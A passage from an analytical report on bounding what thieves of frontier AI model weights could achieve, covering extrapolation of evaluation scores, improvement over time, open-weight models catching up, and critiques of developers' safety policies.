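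Even a perfectly fitted curve predicts only how well a thief would do by simply trying again. Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, and they exclude methods in which the model learns from its failures, such as the rewritten instructions that Wei and colleagues tested. A thief who used such methods could therefore do better than the curve predicts.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a more basic limit. If evaluators make n attempts at each task, the results generally cannot determine pass@k for any k larger than n without further assumptions, however many tasks there are. For example, a model that fails a task 16 times in a row may be unable to do it, or may have a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt. Sixteen attempts hardly distinguish the two, since a model with that chance would still fail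 all of them about 97% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, however, it would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using Brown and colleagues' published data. They calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would fit the results expected from 16 attempts per problem. The highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% in the two mathematics cases and almost to nothing in another. Evaluators who want to extrapolate should therefore make more attempts at each task, not just add tasks.

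Singh and Singh also give a bound that doesn't require a curve. Let q be the chance that the model fails all n attempts at a randomly chosen task. If attempts are independent, the chance of failing k attempts, where k is at least n, is between q<sup>k/n</sup> and q. The lower figure applies if all tasks are equally hard, and the higher one if the unsolved tasks are impossible. Suppose a model fails 40% of tasks after 10 attempts. After 20 attempts it will have solved

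between 1 − 0.4 = 60% and 1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 84%.

After 40 attempts, the upper limit is already 97%. The bound assumes very little, but it becomes useless once the thief has a few times more attempts than the evaluators. It also leaves out sampling error, which would widen the range.

### Extrapolating further training

Evaluators can extend a training curve too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve. With letters chosen for this explanation, the formula is

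R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (P − R<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)<sup>s</sup>),

where R(C) is the score after using C units of compute, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and P is the plateau that the curve approaches. M is the compute that produces half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

This curve can level off below a threshold, so it seems to suit a developer's needs. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeated runs put the plateau within about 2 percentage points.

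But the plateau depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the plateau from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and some methods that looked better early on ended up lower. The plateau evaluators measure is therefore the limit of their own method, and a thief who knew of an improvement like the more precise arithmetic could go well past it with the same model. Khatri and colleagues also tested on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, mostly mathematics, whereas a thief may face tasks quite unlike those used in training.

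Evaluators may not even be able to tell whether there is a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points forever. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. Suppose a model scores 40%, 45% and 50% with 1, 2 and 4 units of compute. A straight line that adds 5 points per doubling fits these scores exactly, and so does an S-shaped curve that starts at 30% and levels off at 60%. With 8 units, the line predicts 55% and the curve 54%, a difference too small for a normal test to detect. With 40 units, the line predicts about 67% and the curve about 59%.

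Cheng and colleagues then continued their two training runs to nearly twice the compute they had used for fitting. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were accurate for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to the skills a hacker needs.

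Both studies support extrapolating to about twice the fitted compute if the model, training method and kind of task stay the same. Neither gives much support for going further, and thieves may have far more than twice the evaluators' compute. The state programme has 100 times the funded team's training budget.

### Converting improvements into training compute

Another approach expresses the thief's improvements as an equivalent amount of original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as

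C′ ÷ C,

where C is the compute that went into the model's original training, and C′ is what it would take to train an unimproved model to the same performance as the improved one. If a model with a new tool does as well as a model that had five times the training compute and no tool, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results. In one case, a better way of checking solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A larger model with roughly 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

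200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8.

Most of the improvements studied had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The method could set a ceiling by testing a model trained with more compute. Suppose a thief's additions could improve the stolen model no more than training it with 20 times as much compute would. If the developer has a model trained with that much compute, and it stays below the threshold without any additions, the stolen model should stay below the threshold even after the thief improves it.

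The ceiling may be too low, because many of the published gains are themselves lower bounds. Researchers often knew only that a small improved model had beaten a particular larger one. Davidson and colleagues also found it hard to combine gains. They suspect that two improvements worth 5 each would be worth less than 25 together, but they had too little data to check. Estimates can also vary widely between tests. Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text and selecting its most common answer had an estimated gain of 6 on one mathematics test and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

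A gain measured on a small model may also be wrong for a large one. And a gain can't be clearly expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute if the unimproved model can't do the task at all. A model without a terminal can't break into a computer however much text it trained on, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to giving it one. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different scaffolds in such cases.

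Even with good estimates, the developer needs a much larger model for comparison, and it won't have one if the thief has taken its largest. Compute-equivalent gains are probably more useful as a warning. A gain of 20 means cheap additions could make a stolen model perform as well as one its developer has not yet built or tested.

### Adding a safety margin

A developer can also accept that its score is too low and leave room for the error. It concludes that the model is below the threshold only if

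measured score + margin < threshold.

Davidson and colleagues recommend this and suggest building the margin into the scoring. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met once the model had passed half the tasks.

A margin usefully makes the assumption explicit but doesn't prove it. The usual evidence is how much later teams have improved on earlier scores, which the previous section reviewed. Relying on that record assumes that the next improvement will be no larger than those already known. The largest of those were far bigger than any margin a developer would be likely to choose.

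The size of a margin also depends on the score. Raising a score from 58% to 64% removes about one failure in seven, but removing the same share of failures at 90% would add only about 1.4 points. Evaluators who copy a margin in percentage points from one test to another could therefore end up with one that is far too large or far too small.

### A worked example

Suppose that evaluators want to show that the funded team could not get more than 70% on a set of hacking tasks, the score at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection. All the numbers here are invented. The evaluators improve one system step by step and keep every improvement:

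| Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 30% |
| Refusals removed | 38% |
| Also trained on similar tasks | 47% |
| Also given repeated attempts | 58% |
| Also improved by a second team | 64% |

Measuring one cumulative system avoids a common mistake. If the evaluators had trained the released model directly, the training might have removed its refusals as well and raised the score from 30% to 47%, a gain of 17 points. Adding the gain from each method measured separately would then give

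30 + 8 + 17 + 11 = 66%

before the second team even started, compared with the real 58%, because the 8 points from removing refusals would count twice. The error can also go the other way, as when a web browser helps only after the model has stopped refusing. Training can even work against repeated attempts. In several of the mathematics tests that Cheng and colleagues ran, reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed at the first attempt and less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024.

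The final score of 64% is 6 points below the threshold, which is little reassurance when the second team has just found another 6 points. The score is also subject to sampling error. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the upper end of the 95% interval is just above the 70% threshold.

Now suppose that the evaluators spent $100,000 on computing and the funded team could spend $1 million. If tenfold more compute adds 8 points, the result is

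64 + 8 = 72%,

and the claim fails. At the same rate of improvement, the remaining 6 points would take only 10<sup>6/8</sup>, or about 5.6 times the evaluators' compute. The claim could survive against a thief with twice their budget, whose extra compute would add about 2.4 points, but not against the thief it is supposed to cover.

The other arguments don't justify passing the model either. The evaluators haven't outperformed a team with ten times their compute. A reference model judged safe at 66% wouldn't help, because the projected score is higher. A 5-point margin would let the model pass at 69%, but the evaluators have reason to expect 8 points.

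The 72% depends on a projection that could be wrong, so it doesn't prove that a thief would reach the threshold. The best remedy is for the evaluators to spend the thief's full budget of a million dollars and measure the system's score. If the score levelled off at 66%, that measurement would replace the projection, which is the most doubtful part of the argument.

### From a score to real harm

A ceiling on a test score still has to be translated into a ceiling on harm. Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation in four steps: choose a measure of the real risk, build a proxy task, find the model's best performance on it, and use the result to estimate a limit on the real risk. So far, this section has covered only performance on the proxy task.

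A low score can be more informative than a high one. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all their simulated networks and most of their hacking challenges. They argue that doing badly on these is strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed to carry out attacks by itself, but that doing well doesn't guarantee it has reached the High threshold. This inference from a low score holds if the proxy task is a necessary part of the attack, or is easier than the attack itself. If the attacker could take a different route, failure on the proxy is much weaker evidence.

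The thief's own people can also fill in what the model lacks. Suppose a project has five steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. If nobody can spot its mistakes, the chance of getting all five right is

0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17%.

A thief with scientists who can recognise and correct most mistakes could be several times more likely to succeed with the same model. Even a model that always fails one step may be enough for a team with an expert who can do that step. The threshold therefore has to describe what the thief and the model could do together. An inability argument that considers only the model may not hold for a funded team.

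A model's score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. In the gpt-oss study, the expert baseline was about 20% on long written answers about biological threats, 54% on finding mistakes in protocols and 80% on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. A score of 70% would be above the expert baseline on the first two tests but below it on the third, so evaluators can't use the same threshold for every test. Ideally, they would set each threshold by running trials in which people attempt the harmless parts of the real work with and without the model, though such trials are expensive.

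*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of problems that can defeat an inability argument about hacking. One is circularity, where evaluators design a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability in question. For example, they might stop the test after a few turns because they don't expect the model to use more, then report that it could not finish. Another is inconsistent use of key terms. "Unable" can easily mean "failed our proxy tasks" in the evidence and "could not help anyone cause serious harm" in the conclusion. A third is that attackers may have abilities the developer doesn't know about.

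### When no bound holds

If none of the five arguments gives a convincing upper bound below the threshold, the developer should treat the model as having crossed it, even though the evidence may only be too weak to rule that out. The developer may end up paying for unnecessary protection, but this avoids the risk of leaving a dangerous model poorly guarded, a mistake that can't be corrected after a theft.

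Anthropic has already made a decision this way with Claude Opus 4, as described earlier. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI did the same when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

The rule doesn't count every model as dangerous, even though nobody can prove what a state programme could not do. A model that fails even easy parts of a task after serious training and thousands of attempts may be too far below the threshold for any plausible improvement to bring it up to that level. Brown and colleagues, for example, found that none of the older Pythia models they tested could solve any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Those models had been trained on less code than the others, so a fair test would also have to train them on code.

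For leading models, the objection is largely right. Evaluators can't outmatch a state, they have no stronger model already judged safe, and they can't reliably extend their curves to a state's budget. If a leading model is anywhere near the threshold, the developer should assume that a state could push it over. It is easier to set a ceiling on what the small group could do, provided the group can't get a copy that someone more skilled has improved. More testing is most likely to change the conclusion for the funded team, because evaluators can afford to match its budget.

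## Updating the estimate after a theft

Somebody who steals a model this month may still be using it in two years, with training methods that nobody knows today. A ceiling on what the thief could do therefore needs a date, because without one it would have to hold against every method anyone ever invents. For example, evaluators can check and renew a claim that the funded team could not get past 70% by June 2027.

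After a theft, the absolute ceiling and the marginal risk move in opposite directions. The stolen copy's absolute ceiling rises as methods improve and computing gets cheaper, while the marginal risk falls as open-weight models catch up. With test scores standing in for risk,

added by the theft = ceiling of the stolen copy − ceiling of the best free model,

where both ceilings are for the same thief on the same date. Both models should also get the same treatment, which the comparison models in the gpt-oss study did not. If the free model is better, the theft adds nothing, because the thief would use the free model. Here is an example with invented scores:

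| Months after the theft | Stolen copy | Best free model | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 6 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 12 | 70% | 74% | 0 points |

If the threshold is 65%, the stolen copy is below it on the day of the theft and above it six months later. Over those six months, the amount the theft adds falls by more than half.

### How much cheaper the same weights get

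*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

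Most of that fall comes from replacing one model with another, so it doesn't help a thief with a fixed set of weights. Someone who had stolen o3 would benefit only from cheaper chips, better software for running the model and any improvements they made to it.

Roodman and Bye put the fall in AI prices at six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute. This must refer to exponential rates, since their comparison with electricity would make no sense otherwise. Compute therefore gets cheaper each year by a factor of about

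13<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 1.5.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the price companies charge for an unchanged AI model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Those prices include the seller's profit, which a thief doesn't pay, so they are only a rough guide to the thief's costs. Together, the two sources suggest that the cost of running the same stolen model falls by perhaps 10% to 35% a year. Better software could make the fall larger, and a shortage of chips could cancel it.

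The difference affects the date attached to a ceiling. In the previous section's invented example, the evaluators measured a score of 64%, and each tenfold increase in compute added 8 points. If compute gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, a thief with the evaluators' budget gains about 1.5 points a year and would take four years to reach the 70% threshold through cheaper compute alone. An evaluator who mistakenly used the 13-fold figure would expect a gain of almost 9 points a year and predict that the thief would reach the threshold in eight months.

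The 13-fold figure is uncertain. Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halve each year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens.

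A thief can still benefit from the full fall in prices by using other models alongside the stolen one. Cheap new models can write practice tasks, grade attempts and do the routine parts of a job, which leaves more of the budget for the steps that need the stolen model.

### Newer training on old weights

Better methods could increase a stolen model's maximum capability much more than cheaper compute could, but few studies have tested this directly. The ideal experiment would apply the best current training methods and scaffolds to a model that is a year or two old. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for dangerous skills.

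The closest case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. On its page *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that turns a raw network into a useful assistant. Both versions use the same raw network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws in software) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
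| ExploitGym (exploits completed, six-hour limit) | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (work by typed commands) | 4.6% | 28.3% |

GLM-5.3 improved least over GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, where GLM-5.2 was already strong, and much more at turning a flaw into a working attack. In outside testing, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

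AISI tested GLM-5.2 in July without any special effort to improve its performance, and judged that its scores probably slightly understated the model's ability. That judgment concerned AISI's own set-up and didn't cover retraining. Anyone who had treated the July scores plus a small allowance as an upper limit would have been badly wrong by mid-August.

Z.ai had the original network, its own training software and engineers who knew the model, advantages that a thief might lack. It doesn't say how much computing power it used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically on hacking tasks in controlled environments. A state programme could plausibly do the same training, but the funded team might manage only part of it.

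Two months is also too short for training methods in general to have improved much, so GLM-5.3 is better evidence that GLM-5.2 had a lot of unused potential than that newer methods can greatly improve old weights. Cursor's second round of training on Kimi K2.5 is also limited evidence about newer methods, because it used far more compute and practice tasks than the first. Either way, a copy of GLM-5.2 stolen in June could have been much more dangerous by August.

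### How fast free models catch up

AISI measured the lag in hacking by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched and comparing their release dates. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

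CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. In overall ability, it was closer to GPT-5.2, which was two months older than Opus 4.6.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. In the two institutes' joint test, it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2's average as step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks.

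The institutes also used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but those scores include credit for partial progress, so an average can hide whether a model ever got as far as running code of its choice on the target. K3 never did, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Someone who stole a leading model in July would therefore have had an ability that the best open model hadn't shown on this test.

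In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in September that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in the comparison, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight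 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index on 3 December and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. A figure for marginal risk therefore needs a date, as a ceiling does.

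The fall in marginal risk also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Some of these lags may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka also counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, but a thief might steal it months earlier. The hacking results can't be applied to biology, where developers may have filtered more of the training data.

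The time open models take to catch up gives a rough idea of how long a theft matters most. If open models trail by six months and a thief takes a model two months after its release, open models should catch up about four months after the theft. If the thief takes it three months before its release, catching up should take about nine months. A thief who improves the stolen copy could stay ahead for longer, though many of the same improvements would also work on open models.

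A thief may switch to a free model before it is as capable as the stolen one, because it could be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model can do the task at all, many attempts with it may be worth more to the thief than a single attempt with the expensive one.

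The free alternatives are weaker for someone with only a home computer. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier. But that person would also struggle to run a large stolen model.

### Why a few months can matter

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his argument that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He reasons that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. He thinks a leak in April would have been bad, but more like an acceleration of existing trends than a step change in risk. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his argument but says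 he is nervous about it.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what a theft of Mythos Preview in April would have done, because defenders had searched critical software for vulnerabilities in between. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A thief with the model in April could have attacked that software before anyone had checked it this way.

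The total risk can be large even if a theft adds little to it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* describes how Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to compromise six recent releases of Firefox. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing and worked before Mozilla's fixes had reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this danger already exists, and stealing a model no better than GLM-5.3 would add almost nothing to it.

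### When small steps add up

Critics object that marginal comparisons let risk grow in small steps. For example, a rule might accept any model that scores no more than 10 points above the best one already available. Kimi K3 would have passed on ExploitBench, where it scored 8 points more than GLM-5.2. Five such steps in a row would each pass, but together they would raise the free baseline from 24% to 64%. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about open releases.

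If a thief publishes the stolen weights, they too become part of the baseline, so the next theft appears to add less. A developer could then use the consequences of one security failure to argue that another would hardly matter.

This is a good reason not to rely on marginal risk alone, but a developer that looked only at the absolute ceiling might spend heavily on containing an old stolen model when a better one was available as a free download. It makes more sense to report both figures for the same date. Defenders can use the absolute ceiling to see what they may have to face, and the developer can use the marginal figure to see how much of that is due to the theft. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses, would also show how much risk a series of small increases had added in total.

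### When to estimate again

The developer still has its own copy of the stolen weights, so it can try new methods on that copy and measure how much they add to the model's capabilities. To make this possible, it should keep the test tasks, training material and records of earlier runs, and protect them as strongly as it protects the weights.

Several kinds of event should prompt a new estimate without waiting for the next scheduled one:

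- Somebody publishes an open-weight model that beats the previous best on the relevant dangerous tasks.
- A new training method, scaffold or dataset substantially improves a model similar to the stolen one.
- The developer's own later version, built on the same raw network, turns out to be much more capable.
- The copy reaches somebody with more skill, money or chips, or appears on the open internet.
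- Investigators find that the thief also took training code, private data or a helpful-only version.
- Evidence from a real attack shows the model doing something that the evaluators thought it couldn't do.
- The model solves nearly all of the test tasks, so that the score can no longer show improvement.

Some of these events change only one of the two figures. A better open model lowers the marginal risk but does not change the stolen copy's ceiling, unless the thief can use the new model to improve the stolen one. In that case, the evaluators need to repeat both measurements.

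A simple schedule can catch gradual changes that no single event would reveal:

| Time since discovery of the theft | What to do |
|---|---|
| First week | Revise the last estimate for what was taken and who probably has it |
| One month | Repeat the main tests with current methods on the stolen version and the best free model |
| Every three months for the first year | Repeat both measurements and set new dates |
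| Every six months after that | Do the same until a free model beats the stolen one on every relevant task |

How often to review the estimate is a matter of judgement, but once a year would be too infrequent. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months, and open models could catch up with a stolen one before the first yearly review. Each new ceiling should remain valid until at least the review after next, so that the developer isn't relying on an expired figure if a review is delayed.

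Before a theft, the developer needs to look further ahead, because it has to choose its security while it still controls the weights. A ceiling dated at least a year after a possible theft would cover the time open models have recently taken to catch up on hacking. The date should probably be later for biology, where there is less evidence that open models catch up as quickly.

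## Reporting the estimate and acting on it

Leading developers publish policies on how they test models for dangerous skills and how they protect models based on the results. These policies should include an estimate of what a thief could do, because it affects how well the weights need to be guarded. But the policies treat theft unevenly. Anthropic used to tell its testers to assume theft and no longer does, while OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as a step before publishing weights. Neither company promises to publish what its testers spent or how much more a better-funded thief might get from the model.

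### Whether testers have to assume a theft

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, testers "should assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities". They therefore had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its skills. They also had to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Finally, they had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, expert prompting and fine-tuning.

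The required minimum was much less demanding. Testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, but they didn't have to train it on the dangerous task. The policy also considered only methods that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The funded team roughly fits that description, but a state programme could do far more.

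OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly aims to approximate the full capability that the expected adversary could extract. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds. However, they adjust their effort to the access they expect the adversary to have, for example by fine-tuning a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The passage doesn't mention theft, so a tester could follow it and never fine-tune a closed model, even though someone who stole the model could fine-tune it.

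OpenAI also assumes that when it fine-tunes a model below its "High" threshold, the new model will not normally need further safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The assumption may be reasonable for small adjustments that OpenAI makes itself, but it is a poor guide to what a thief could do, because a thief would choose whatever fine-tuning raised the dangerous skill most.

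Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, no longer includes instructions for eliciting a model's abilities. Instead, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that theft of the weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This standard addresses the risk more directly, since a low test score is only one part of such an argument. But it lets developers decide how thoroughly to test, and Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

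### Which thieves the argument has to cover

The new policy names different people at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Who must not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Security this would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Attackers in general, including well-resourced teams | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
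| Automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI | Any user, including those backed by leading states, and the company's own staff | Roughly SL4, with strict internal controls |

Matching the argument to the attacker makes sense, but the first row doesn't cover the possibility that individuals and small teams get the weights from another thief. A state that can already make known weapons may gain little from the model, but it could still leak or lose its copy. A developer that guards only against opportunists is assuming this won't happen, and should explain why.

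The third row is also weaker than it looks, because SL4 on RAND's scale protects against most state-backed groups but not against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking for protection against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible safety rules. It would not treat states or companies that follow such rules as threats to each other's weights.

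Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations alone. For new chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as the AI Safety Level 3 measures it applied to Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 aimed those measures at criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks. It left out states that specifically target the company, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

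That reasoning works only if the testers can do what a state could do with the model. The same policy had them imitate a moderately resourced group, so even a very low score would have been weak evidence about what a state programme could do.

Anthropic also excluded employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But one employee would be enough if the stolen weights then appeared online. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic made this change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4.

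Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' policies. They gave Google DeepMind 75% for tying its capability levels to RAND's security levels and explaining why. For example, DeepMind argues that losing a model able to speed up AI research could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern powerful AI. OpenAI got 10%, the lowest score they mention on this point, because it doesn't state how much security would be enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, constant monitoring and a rule that several people must approve access to unreleased weights, so outsiders can learn which protections OpenAI uses but not which thieves it expects them to stop.

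### Commitments that depend on other companies

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not protect a model well enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the rewritten policy removed that language and changed SL4 security from a company commitment to an industry recommendation. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would overtake it.

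Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still view the change fairly positively, partly because Anthropic kept its existing protections and partly because they doubted it would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them.

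Another of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive security or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The same incentive can affect estimates of a ceiling. These depend on many judgements about curves, margins and thieves, so people who want a lower figure can usually find a defensible way to get one. Milder consequences reduce that temptation, but they also mean that an honest estimate may have less effect.

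Google DeepMind and OpenAI also take competitors' behaviour into account. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3 of DeepMind's framework introduced comparisons with competitors as a possible justification for deploying a model. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the release has happened and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

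### Leaving room for improvement

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic told its testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic dropped both figures and asked testers to match the efforts they expected from adversaries.

Assuming the 1% referred to training compute, it would have been a poor estimate of a thief's budget. For gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, 1% is 21,000 hours, or about $63,000 at $3 an hour. That is about a sixteenth of the funded team's training budget. For a model that cost $200 million to train, 1% is $2 million, twice the funded team's training budget. A thief's budget doesn't grow with the developer's, so it is better to choose which kind of thief to model first and then set the testing budget to match.

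The sixfold buffer failed for a different reason. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed one set of evaluations to establish the buffer (the review is still on its page of policy changes; Anthropic, 2026). With its methods, the company could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Version 2.2 allowed for later improvements more flexibly. Anthropic left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it enough to cross a threshold. Testers also had to forecast informally how much results would rise as methods improved before the next full round of tests. Six months of accumulated improvements were enough to trigger a new round, even for an existing model. Anthropic said these future effects were very difficult to estimate. Its approach was still better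 than reporting a score with no date, although an informal forecast gives outsiders little to check.

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get from the model later. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed, but its framework sets no interval for repeating them. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* adds "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft has committed to evaluating models again at least every six months to account for improvements such as fine-tuning and better tools.

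Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. To meet the code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

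Those exceptions make sense when only OpenAI can change the model, but they don't work for a stolen copy, because the thief may keep improving it after OpenAI has stopped. OpenAI also lists a serious incident as a reason to update a report, and a theft should count as one.

### High grades for promises

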